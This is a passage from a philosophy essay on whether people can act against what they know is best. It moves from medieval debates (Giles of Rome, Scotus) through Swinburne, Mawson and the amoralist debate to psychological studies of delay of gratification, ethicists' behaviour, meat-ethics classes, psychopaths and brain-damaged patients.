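- people can't hold back from what reason dictates, and this is the nature of the will, not compulsion;
- once people have concluded what to do, their will is no longer free, and the law punishes them only to correct their ignorance and to teach others.

Tempier's list gives a reason for rejecting the first of these theses. If right reason were enough for a right will, people with knowledge wouldn't need God's grace, which was the heresy of Pelagius. This argument can't persuade anyone who doubts the doctrine of grace, but Hoffmann describes a worry that doesn't depend on that doctrine. If people always choose what seems best to them, and can't control what seems best, they don't seem to control their choices. A bad choice would then be a miscalculation, which nobody makes on purpose. This is the old complaint that Socrates's view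 excuses everyone. It gives us a reason to hope that knowledge doesn't govern choice, but it isn't evidence for that conclusion.

Some years later, the Paris masters of theology accepted the proposition that "there is no evil in the will unless there is error in reason", which seemed to contradict the bishop. Kent also gives a weaker wording, which requires only a lack of knowledge rather than an error. The proposition came from Giles of Rome, whom Tempier had investigated in 1277. Historians have traditionally dated its acceptance to Giles's return to Paris in 1285. Robert Wielockx argued that the masters had accepted it in March 1277, but Ludwig Hödl replied that no surviving text mentions it before 1285 or 1286.

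Henry of Ghent had advised Tempier on the list and had also taken part in the masters' meeting, so he had good reason to want the list to agree with what the masters had said. He pointed out that they had said only that an evil will never occurs without error or ignorance, not that the error causes the evil will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giles of Rome* reports that Giles himself thought malice in the will corrupts a person's judgement, rather than the reverse. Kent gives Giles's example of fornication, which a person can think of as pleasant or as disordered. The person settles how it looks to him by choosing which aspect to dwell on. Caulfield likewise takes Aquinas to mean that the ignorance in every sin is its effect rather than its cause.

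If Giles is right and Ana keeps all her true beliefs until the evening is over, she won't have taken the trip. But her beliefs won't have stopped her. A bad choice would have made her lose one of them, so if she still has them all, we can infer that she didn't make one. Similarly, we can infer from a dry pavement that it hasn't rained, but a dry pavement doesn't prevent rain. Socrates would be right that people who do wrong are always mistaken about something, but teaching them the truth wouldn't protect them, because they could lose a true belief by choosing badly.

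### Scotus on refusing what reason recommends

John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who taught at Oxford and Paris around 1300, thought that a person could sin without any error. Soliani (2023), in *Velle malum sub ratione mali*, quotes him dividing sins by their source. Some come from passion, some from ignorance, and some purely from the freedom of the will, with no passion or mistake in reasoning. Scotus considered this last kind the fullest sin, because nothing else entices the person to it.

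Scotus adopted Anselm's two inclinations but gave them different roles. The inclination to advantage is natural, and a creature without freedom could have it. The inclination to justice makes a person free, because it lets her restrain her pursuit of advantage. When she judges by reason that she should do something, she can accept it, reject it or not choose. On Soliani's reading, Scotus still accepted the guise of the good, though he thought that nobody had adequately proved it. On this view, a person who sins freely sees something good in what she does. William of Ockham went further and held that people can want evil because it is evil.

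On Scotus's view, Ana could review all her true beliefs, feel no craving, and still book the trip. A follower of Aquinas would ask what could lead her to do it. Scotus can answer that the trip is good in some ways and that a free person isn't bound to choose the greater good. That explains why she might go, but not why she would go *rather than* repay. Davidson found the same explanation missing in every akratic act.

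Aquinas can't explain why one angel considered God's rule and another, who knew it just as well, did not. Hoffmann finds that every medieval author he studies, on either side of the debate, at least implicitly concedes that nothing a person knows or fails to know can fully explain an evil choice. Most of them still thought that something goes wrong in the sinner's thinking, so they denied what Hoffmann calls "clear-eyed evildoing", which is doing evil while fully aware that it is evil and will also harm oneself.

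### Swinburne's perfectly free being

The angels knew a great deal, but not everything. Richard Swinburne considers a being who does. He argues in *The Coherence of Theism* that anyone who is both omniscient and perfectly free must be perfectly good. Bowen (2012), in *Swinburne on the Perfect Goodness of God*, published an exchange of emails in which he set out the argument in numbered steps and Swinburne suggested improvements, then approved the result. Slightly shortened, it runs:

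1. An omniscient person knows of every action open to them whether it is the best, one of several equally good best actions, merely good, or bad.
2. A perfectly free person does what they believe to be the best action, so far as they can. If they believe that several are equally best, they do one of those, and if they believe there is no best, they do a good one. They never do what they believe to be bad.
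3. Someone can be both omniscient and perfectly free.
4. So a person who is both always does the best action, or an equally good best action, or a good action where there is no best, and never does a bad one.

The provision for cases with no best action is meant to cover examples like the creation of solar systems. If solar systems are good, then however many God creates, he could have done better by creating more.

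Omniscience gives the person true beliefs about which actions are good. The second premise has to establish that they will act on those beliefs, which depends on what "perfectly free" means. Swinburne means that no cause influences the person's choices, and in particular that no desire pulls them away from what they see reason to do. He thinks that to recognise an action as good is to recognise a reason for doing it. Someone who sees that the reasons favour one action and then does another must, in his view, be under the influence of something other than reason, as human beings often are. So Swinburne doesn't claim that omniscience alone would make anyone good. If Ana has a strong desire for the trip, she isn't perfectly free in his sense, and his argument doesn't apply to her.

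Scotus would reject the second premise even for a being without contrary desires, because he thought that being free means being able to refuse what reason recommends. Swinburne can answer that such a refusal would be unintelligible. But Anselm and Scotus accepted that a free choice may have no further explanation, so Swinburne needs to show that they were wrong. He could avoid the dispute by defining a perfectly free person as one who does what they believe best, but this would make the premise true by definition, as Hare did with his claim about "ought".

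Humeans would object that a being with no desires could know which action was best and still do nothing. Swinburne could give his being a desire for whatever is good. But then freedom from contrary desires would not be enough. The being would also need the right desires, which are a large part of what Aristotle meant by virtue.

Wesley Morriston has questioned whether an omniscient being that couldn't choose evil would deserve moral praise. Many theists say God allows evil because moral goodness requires the freedom to choose between good and evil. Morriston (1985), in *Is God "Significantly Free?"*, replies that on this view a God who can't choose evil would himself lack moral goodness. He adds that God could have given every creature an irresistible impulse to do right, which would have made them kind, compassionate and more like God than we are. This objection concerns how much credit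 the being deserves, so Morriston can make it while agreeing that the being would never do wrong.

### Mr A goes sailing

In a later paper, Morriston argued that a being who can't choose evil isn't all-powerful either. He imagined a being called D, who has great power but can't bring himself to cause a sunset or a baby's smile unless some greater evil requires it. Nobody would call D all-powerful. Morriston asked why we should judge a God who can't bring himself to do evil any differently.

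According to Mawson (2002), in *Omnipotence and necessary moral perfection are compatible*, Aquinas holds that people choose evil only from ignorance or weakness. Mawson thinks this omits cases like that of Mr A, who wants to leave his wife for Ms B without losing half of his assets in the divorce. Mr A takes his wife, who can't swim, out on their yacht and pushes her overboard. He reports an accident, collects the insurance and lives happily with Ms B for the rest of his life. He knows that murder is wrong and counts this as a reason against it, and no passion overcomes him. He murders her because he has worked out that doing so gives him the best chance of getting what he wants. Mawson thinks that if we are honest, we will remember making smaller choices in the same way.

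Mr A isn't akratic, because he does what he thinks best overall. Mawson says that if moral reasons always outweigh other reasons, Mr A has misjudged their weight, which someone with all true beliefs couldn't do. If moral reasons don't always outweigh the others, Mr A may not have been mistaken about anything. His case therefore shows that people can do what they know to be *wrong*, but it doesn't refute the claim that nobody acts against what they know to be *best*. To refute that claim, Mawson would need a Mr A who agreed that he had more reason to spare his wife, and drowned her anyway without being weak-willed. Mawson thinks no such person could exist, since he counts giving in to a desire one believes unreasonable as weakness of will.

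Mawson's God is never in Mr A's position, because an omnipotent being can get anything it reasonably wants without doing wrong. So God's goodness depends on his power as well as his knowledge. Ana doesn't have that power. However much she knows, she has only enough money to either repay her friend or see the sea.

Mawson at first held that the ability to choose evil was a defect in human beings as well, but he withdrew this in *Freedom, human and divine* (2005). He asks you to imagine that a friend on holiday has left you to open her post. Three job offers arrive, and you know that she would be wrong to take one of them and would be miserable if she did. You could keep quiet about that letter and she would never find out. Most people feel that there is some reason to tell her, which suggests that the ability to choose wrongly is worth having. Mawson thinks it is worth having for people who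 don't know everything, because they sometimes have good grounds for thinking that a wrong act is the most reasonable one. It would be no use to God, and by this reasoning it would be no use to Ana either, since she already knows which act is best. She might still have the ability, though, because people can have abilities that are no use to them.

### The amoralist

Swinburne imagines a person with no desires that could lead them to do wrong. Philosophers who discuss the amoralist instead imagine someone with no desire to do right, and ask whether that person could still make sincere moral judgements.

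In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), David Brink describes a sceptic who agrees that morality requires something of him but asks why he should care. Brink thinks that we understand this question and that philosophers ought to answer it. If motivational internalism were true, nobody who was wholly unmoved could seriously ask it. An internalist may reply, as Hare did, that the amoralist is only reporting other people's opinions. Brink allows that some people talk like this, but an amoralist might think that everyone around him is mistaken about what is right, and care no more about the truth than about their opinions.

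Michael Smith replied in *The Moral Problem* (1994) with the example of a woman, blind from birth, who has a device that lets her feel the colours of surfaces through her skin. She calls tomatoes red and grass green as reliably as anyone else, but some philosophers would still deny that she fully understands the word "red", because she has never seen anything red. Smith leaves that question open, but he argues that if reliable use isn't enough to show that she has mastered colour words, an externalist can't prove that the amoralist makes moral judgements just by pointing out that he applies "right" to the right actions.

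Smith also argued that externalists misdescribe good people. Suppose you intend to vote for one party and a friend convinces you that it would be right to vote for another. If you are a good person, your motivation will change along with your judgement. An externalist has to explain the change by a standing desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Smith objected that good people care directly about honesty, fairness and the people they love, and that caring about these things only because they are right makes a fetish of morality. Ana's friend, for example, might be hurt to learn that Ana cared about her friend's rent only as a way of doing right.

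Sigrún Svavarsdóttir defended externalism in "Moral Cognitivism and Motivation" (1999) with the example of Patrick, who could easily help a stranger suffering political persecution. Virginia, who has taken risks to help someone in the same position, tells him that he is morally obliged to act. He agrees but says that he can't be bothered. When she points out that he would have to give up almost nothing, he answers that the sacrifice isn't the problem and that he just doesn't care about such things. Afterwards he shows no regret.

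Patrick may be insincere or depressed, or he may not understand what Virginia is saying. Svavarsdóttir argues that he may also mean what he says, and that this explanation of his behaviour is as respectable as the others. Anyone who rules it out before looking at the evidence needs to give a reason. She also denies that the desire to be moral is a fetish. It can lead people to care about something for its own sake, as when a man starts visiting an elderly neighbour because he thinks he ought to, and after a while goes because he likes her. This seems a good answer to Smith, since the man's sense of duty hasn't kept him from caring about his neighbour.

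Smith's own theory gives Socrates less support than his criticism of the amoralist suggests. He thinks that judging an act right is roughly judging that you would want to do it if you were fully rational. But he expects this judgement to motivate people only if they are practically rational, so Ana could be indifferent to repaying and still have all her true beliefs, including the belief that she would want to repay if she were fully rational.

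### What neither side may assume

Internalists beg the question if their only reason for denying that Patrick makes a moral judgement is that he isn't moved by it. They need other evidence, such as evidence that people like Patrick can't explain why an act is wrong, or can't tell a moral rule from a rule of etiquette, as psychologists have tried to show about psychopaths.

Externalists beg the question if they stipulate in a story that a person's judgement is sincere and then offer the story as proof that such a person is possible. A story can be easy to follow and still describe something impossible. For example, we can follow a story about a woman who uses only a straightedge and compass to draw a square exactly equal in area to a given circle, even though Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that this is impossible.

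Both sides in the debate over the angels risked assuming what they needed to prove. A follower of Aquinas can't infer that Lucifer was failing to consider God's rule merely from his breaking it. Nor can a follower of Scotus infer that Lucifer made no error merely from the belief that he was fully to blame, since opponents doubt that anyone could be fully to blame.

Svavarsdóttir's method of comparing explanations seems the fairest, and it supports her view most clearly in a case like the nurse's. An internalist might say that Patrick has never understood what obligations are, just as the woman with the device has never seen red. But the nurse is more like a painter who loses her sight at fifty and still knows what red is. She learned what kindness requires during the years when it moved her, so she could have kept that understanding when she stopped caring. An internalist could accept this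 and require only that a person has at some time been moved by her moral judgements, but Ana could meet that requirement and still be indifferent tonight.

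## What studies of behaviour show

No psychologist can recruit someone like Ana, because nobody has all true beliefs. A follower of Socrates can suspect that a volunteer who behaves badly has made a mistake the researchers didn't detect, and a follower of Aristotle can credit a volunteer's good behaviour to her upbringing. Researchers also measure how often people do things, whereas Socrates claimed that nobody *ever* acts against knowledge. But philosophers on both sides rely on narrower claims about ordinary people, some of which psychologists can test. For example, Penner's account implies that people change their minds just before they give in, and Svavarsdóttir assumes in her story of Patrick that someone can judge an act obligatory without being moved to do it.

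### Children who stop waiting

The best evidence for Penner's view comes from children waiting for a treat. In *Why not wait*, Karniol and Miller (1983) ran three studies with 158 third-graders, who could have a less attractive reward at once or a more attractive one if they waited. When the better reward was in front of them, the children thought less of it after ten minutes than at the start, but only if the two rewards had seemed almost equally good at first. Children stopped waiting soonest under the conditions that had made the better reward lose most of its appeal.

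So a child who gives up may no longer see much point in waiting. In Big Questions Online's *What Does Science Suggest About Self-Control Early in Life*, Holton takes research of this kind to show that temptation tends to shift people's judgements. A child whose judgement had shifted before she gave up would not be akratic, though she might be weak-willed in Holton's sense. But Karniol and Miller compared groups, so they didn't show that each child who gave up had first changed her mind. A child could also think less of a reward without judging that it would be better to stop waiting for it.

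Nisan and Koriat (1977), in *Children's Actual Choices and Their Conception of the Wise Choice*, asked 162 kindergarten children to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later and, as a separate measure of their judgement, to guess what a smart child or a stupid child would choose. The children expected the smart child to wait more often than they waited themselves. Some of them, it seems, took the small reward while thinking it wiser to wait. That looks like akrasia, but Hare would ask whether they really thought waiting was wiser or were only repeating what adults call smart.

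In a later experiment, Nisan and Koriat (1984) gave children arguments either for waiting for a reward or for taking one immediately. Those who switched to waiting tended to stick to it three weeks later, while those who switched to the immediate reward were more likely to return to their original choice. This result fits Socrates' claim in the *Meno* that reasons tie down true beliefs. But children become more willing to wait as they grow, especially between about six and eight, so some who switched to waiting may have been about to do so anyway.

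What children look at also affects how long they wait. Mischel, Ebbesen and Zeiss (1972), in *Cognitive and Attentional Mechanisms in Delay of Gratification*, found that preschool children waited much longer when something distracted them from the rewards. Holton adds that even the sight of the reward for waiting makes people more likely to give in. This is odd if people act only on their opinion of what is best, because seeing two marshmallows on the table is a reminder of the reason to wait. It fits better with Mele's explanation that looking at food makes a child want to eat it, whatever she thinks best. Still, Mischel and colleagues timed how long the children waited and didn't ask them at the end what they thought best.

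Obdrzalek used the marshmallow experiments against Socrates, arguing that the children could hardly have judged one marshmallow better than two. But some of them may have doubted that they would get two. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2012) tested 28 children. Before the marshmallow test, the adult in charge gave half of them a reason for distrust by promising better art supplies and coming back without them. According to Scientific American's *To Predict Success in Children, Look Beyond Willpower*, children with a reliable adult waited about 12 minutes for the second marshmallow, and those with an unreliable adult waited about 3.

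Giving up can also be reasonable when someone doesn't know how long the wait will last. In *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification*, McGuire and Kable found that in several situations people expect a longer remaining wait the longer they have already waited, as a caller on hold might. A child who reasons like this can start waiting, change her mind and take the single marshmallow without being akratic or misjudging the pleasure. So the marshmallow experiments are weaker evidence against Socrates than they first appear.

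### Preferences that reverse

Psychologists use a *discount curve* to describe how a reward's value to someone falls as the wait for it gets longer. On a hyperbolic curve, the value falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more gently after that. Suppose a reward's value to someone now is its amount divided by (1 + 0.2 × the number of days she must wait). She can have either 50 on a given day or 100 ten days later.

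| When she chooses | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the 50 is due | 50 ÷ 7 = 7.1 | 100 ÷ 9 = 11.1 | The 100 |
| 5 days before | 50 ÷ 2 = 25 | 100 ÷ 4 = 25 | Neither |
| The day it is due | 50 ÷ 1 = 50 | 100 ÷ 3 = 33.3 | The 50 |

The rewards stay the same and the gap between them is always ten days, but her preference reverses once the 50 is less than five days away. This wouldn't happen if each day of delay reduced a reward's pull by the same percentage. At 5 per cent a day, the 100 would always have about 1.2 times the pull of the 50, so she would prefer it throughout.

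The psychiatrist George Ainslie popularised hyperbolic curves as an explanation of temptation, and people do reverse their choices as these curves predict. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack a week ahead, then let them choose again when the snacks arrived. Many who had first chosen a healthy snack switched to an unhealthy one.

In *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* on The Brains Blog, Nora Heinzelmann argues that discounting is a powerful model of weak-willed behaviour because it predicts when someone's preferences will reverse. The discount curve roughly fits Socrates' claim that near pleasures look larger. But researchers usually work out the curve from people's choices, so it describes what they prefer, not what they judge best. When the woman in the table takes the 50, the numbers are the same whether she has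 come to think it better, as Penner would say, or thinks the 100 is better but wants the 50 more, as Mele would say.

Neil Levy sides with those who think that judgement shifts, and models the shift on changes in the brain's dopamine system in drug addiction. This would help Penner explain Tenenbaum's divorce lawyer, who seemed to drop a well-founded judgement and take it up again for no good reason, since a disturbance in the brain could change her judgement without giving her a reason. But addiction may be a poor guide to why a lawyer gossips at a party, and someone would still have to show that her judgement changed.

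### From intention to action

People who already jog will usually say that they intend to jog, so a correlation between intention and behaviour doesn't show that intentions make much difference. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a control group. The effect was 0.66 on intentions and 0.36 on behaviour, measured by *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of the controls but scored higher on behaviour than only about 64 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no effect.

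For exercise, Ryan Rhodes and Lauren Dickau (2012) found a wider gap, with effects of 0.45 on intentions and only 0.15 on behaviour. Sheeran and Webb conclude in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* that changing people's intentions doesn't guarantee they will behave differently.

An intention is normally closer to action than a judgement about what is best. Mele's smoker Joe, for example, judged that he should quit before he decided to. So if people often fail to do what they intend, they probably also fail to do much of what they judge best. But some of these failures aren't akrasia, because people also forget, fall ill, run out of time or sensibly change their plans. A study that only counts visits to the gym can't distinguish these cases from akrasia.

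Still, what people think does affect what they do. In *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, Sheeran, Maki and colleagues analysed 193 experimental tests of attempts to change what people thought of a healthy habit, what they believed others expected, or how confident they were of managing it. Each kind of change led to modest changes in behaviour. But attitudes include feelings as well as beliefs, so these results don't isolate the effect of belief.

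### Whether ethicists behave better

If people do wrong because they don't know what is right, we might expect ethicists to behave better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, describe how they tested this over several years. They sent professors more than 3,000 emails that appeared to come from undergraduates. Ethicists answered 62 per cent of them, other philosophers 59 per cent, and professors in other fields 58 per cent, differences small enough to be due to chance. They also looked up voting records, checked who had paid to attend conferences, and counted the cups that audiences left behind. Ethics did worse on one measure, the return of library books. Among fairly obscure philosophy books that were off the shelves of leading libraries, 8.5 per cent of the ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent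 of the others.

Schwitzgebel and Rust gave 17 measures equal weight and estimated that ethicists fell short of the relevant standard 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 31.0 per cent for other philosophers. They admit that they chose behaviour that was easy to count. They didn't examine, for example, whether ethicists speak more gently to their children.

Ethicists, other philosophers and other professors differed more in their opinions than in their conduct. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* also reports a survey of 573 professors, in which 60 per cent of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of other professors. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the other professors.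 Across all the issues in the survey, ethicists' conduct matched their opinions about as loosely as the other professors' did.

Schönegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved much like other professors, except that they were more opposed to eating meat and more likely to report avoiding it.

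Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, take their findings as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over moral opinion and conduct. That seems fair, but Socrates can mostly avoid the challenge, because nearly everyone knows they should answer their students, and a theory of obligation adds little to that knowledge. The results about meat are harder for him, because American ethicists did hold stricter opinions and didn't clearly act on them. But many may have thought eating meat slightly bad and, all things considered, still worth it. If so, they were following their better judgement, as Mr A was, though on a much smaller scale.

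### One class on eating meat

Surveys of professors can't show how changing people's moral opinions would affect their behaviour. Schwitzgebel reviewed the research on teaching ethics in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2013) and found too little to draw a conclusion. He later ran a controlled trial with the philosophers Cokelet and Singer, reported in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020). They divided 1,332 students in four large classes at a Californian university into two groups. One group read a ten-page argument against eating meat, discussed it for fifty minutes and could watch a video about factory farms. The other group did similar work on charity. Cokelet and Singer predicted that the first group would buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable change.

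Schwitzgebel was wrong. About a week later, 43 per cent of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who had discussed charity. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. Few if any students became vegetarians, but many seem to have cut down a little. However, when the researchers sent out $10 vouchers for one restaurant, only 10 per cent of the students who used them in each group bought a meal without meat.

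The trial had other weaknesses. The assignment wasn't fully random, and every instructor who taught the meat classes was a vegetarian. Nina Strohminger, a psychologist, told Scientific American that she couldn't rule out some unknown difference between the groups, and that even a real effect might be "easy come, easy go". Schwitzgebel suspected that the company of vegetarians had influenced students more than the argument had.

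In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) repeated the earlier study with 730 students and mostly non-vegetarian instructors. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent. Among the 113 students with receipts who took the classes, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent. It hardly changed among 226 students who hadn't taken them. The students of non-vegetarian instructors also cut down on meat, so the first result probably didn't depend on having a vegetarian instructor.

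This time only half of the students saw the film. The film made no detectable difference to their opinions, but those who saw it cut their meat purchases from 30 to 21 per cent, while the others cut theirs from 30 to 25 per cent. If the difference is real, seeing the animals changed what people did without further changing what they thought was right, as Murdoch might have expected. But with fewer than 60 students in each half, the difference could easily be chance.

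Other researchers have found that teaching affects what people eat. As Schwitzgebel and colleagues report, Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante (2020) gave economics students a talk on meat, health and the climate. The share of their meals with meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then gradually rose again within the year, but the team later found a lasting reduction in three years of data. *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025) reports a far larger effect, but on a single meal. In that study, 72.7 per cent of participants who had watched a video about the environment chose a vegetarian or vegan meal, against 29.4 per cent of those who had watched an unrelated video.

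Socrates was therefore right that teaching can improve conduct, if eating less meat is an improvement. It is less clear that teaching does this by changing beliefs. In the first trial, thinking factory-farmed meat unethical was only weakly correlated with the share of a student's purchases that contained meat (−0.13, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship). An argument can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Students who read that they should give to charity instead of buying luxuries were less inclined than the others to say they would avoid luxuries.

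### What people say they believe

In the second trial, students who called factory-farmed meat unethical still bought meat in 35 per cent of their larger purchases. These purchases may not all be cases of akrasia. As with the ethicists, a student could think the burger wrong and still worth having. She might also have answered to please the professor. Schwitzgebel and Rust looked for signs of dishonest or careless answers in their own survey and found at least one suspicious answer from 56 per cent of the philosophers.

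Even an honest answer is weak evidence of what someone believed when she acted. The student filled in the questionnaire and bought her lunch at different times. She could have changed her mind when she ordered and changed it back later, as Penner's man did with the cookie, or she could have ordered without thinking about animals.

Researchers can study temptation closer to when it happens by asking people about it during the day. Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues (2012) gave 205 adults in Germany devices that prompted them several times a day for a week to report what they wanted, whether they had tried to resist and whether they had given in. The participants reported 7,827 desires. They acted on about 17 per cent of the desires they tried to resist, and about 70 per cent of those they did not try to resist. Some of the failures were probably akrasia, in which people gave in while still believing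 they should resist. But others may have given in because they no longer believed this, and many of the reports described desires that had already passed.

A researcher could stand at the counter and ask each student, as she paid, whether she thought it best to buy the burger. But the question would bring her opinion to mind and so prevent some of the lapses he wanted to observe. If he ignored her answer and inferred her opinion from what she bought, he would be following Hare, and could never find anyone acting against her judgement. The most he can do is collect several signs of what she thinks, such as her reasons, her advice to friends and her regret, and ask which explanation fits them best.

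### Psychopaths and the rules

The same problem affects attempts to find a real amoralist. Psychopaths are natural candidates, since they often harm people without guilt. An internalist can say that they don't really make moral judgements, and James Blair (1995) seemed to have found evidence for this. He told ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals about children who hurt somebody, damaged something, or broke only a convention, such as the rule against talking in class. He asked whether each act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Most people, including young children, say that talking would be all right and hitting would not.

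The psychopaths did not distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Surprisingly, they said that talking in class would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, rather than treating hitting as only a breach of convention. Blair suggested that they wanted to show how well they had learned the rules, perhaps in the hope of release. They also referred less often to the victim's suffering when they explained why an act was wrong.

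If Blair's explanation is right, the psychopaths may have understood the difference and hidden it. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) removed the incentive to call everything wrong. They gave 109 prisoners a mixed list of acts, told them that people had rated half of the acts as wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to identify that half. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores did about as well as those with low scores, although some traits, including a lack of emotion, were linked to slightly worse results.

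Maaike Cima and colleagues (2010) compared how 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 people from outside the criminal justice system judged dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. All three groups thought it less acceptable to cause the harm by physical contact than from a distance, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers was the same as everyone else's. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. In 2018, Julia Marshall and colleagues combined 23 studies with more than 4,000 participants and found that psychopathy was only weakly linked to unusual moral judgements.

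So psychopaths seem to know far more about morality than Blair's results suggested. But Aharoni's team asked prisoners which acts *other people* had rated as wrong, and someone could answer correctly without making a moral judgement of his own. By removing the incentive to exaggerate, they also made it easier for an internalist to say that the prisoners were using "wrong" in Hare's inverted commas. None of these researchers showed that psychopaths lack all moral motivation, and a man with a little of it could still commit terrible crimes.

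### People who stopped caring after brain damage

Adina Roskies (2003) argued that some patients with brain damage are better examples, because nobody doubts that they once understood morality. They have injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. The best-known, EVR, was a successful accountant until he had an operation for a tumour at 35. Afterwards he couldn't keep a job, lost his savings in a foolish business venture and went through two divorces. But he remained intelligent, and on a standard test of moral reasoning he did at least as well as most people.

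People's palms usually sweat slightly when they see disturbing pictures. Patients like EVR often don't respond this way, though they can describe what is disturbing about the pictures. Roskies took this as a sign that they lack motivation, and concluded that they sincerely judge that they ought to do things but aren't moved to do them. If she is right, they are real counterparts of the exhausted nurse.

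Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine (2008) replied that EVR was a poor example of an amoralist, because his main trouble was managing his life, not calmly doing what he thought wrong. The tests also asked what people in a story should do, and he might have answered well without ever judging, when he had to act himself, "I ought to do this now." Michael Cholbi (2006) argued that what people do is part of our evidence for what they believe, so if a patient isn't moved at all, we have some reason to doubt that he has the moral belief. A failure to sweat is also weak evidence that a patient isn't moved, since what Hume called calm passions might move someone without making him sweat.

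Some evidence suggests that the injury also changes moral judgement. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave six such patients a set of dilemmas. In one, soldiers will find and kill a group of hidden villagers unless someone smothers a crying baby. The patients were more willing than other people to approve of such acts. But they gave ordinary answers in many other cases, and Roskies's argument requires only that some judgements survive without the motivation.

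Michael Smith's internalism is compatible with all of this if the patients are practically irrational. Roskies's argument works best against the claim that nobody could make a moral judgement and be unmoved by it, but even there it needs better evidence that the patients have no motivation at all.

The age of injury seems to matter. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two adults who had similar injuries before they were 16 months old. Like EVR, they behaved badly and seemed to feel little remorse, but unlike him they also did poorly on tests of moral reasoning. Two people are a very small sample, and early damage can disrupt much else in a child's development. But the findings are what one would expect if McDowell is right that people need to care in order to *learn* what kindness requires.
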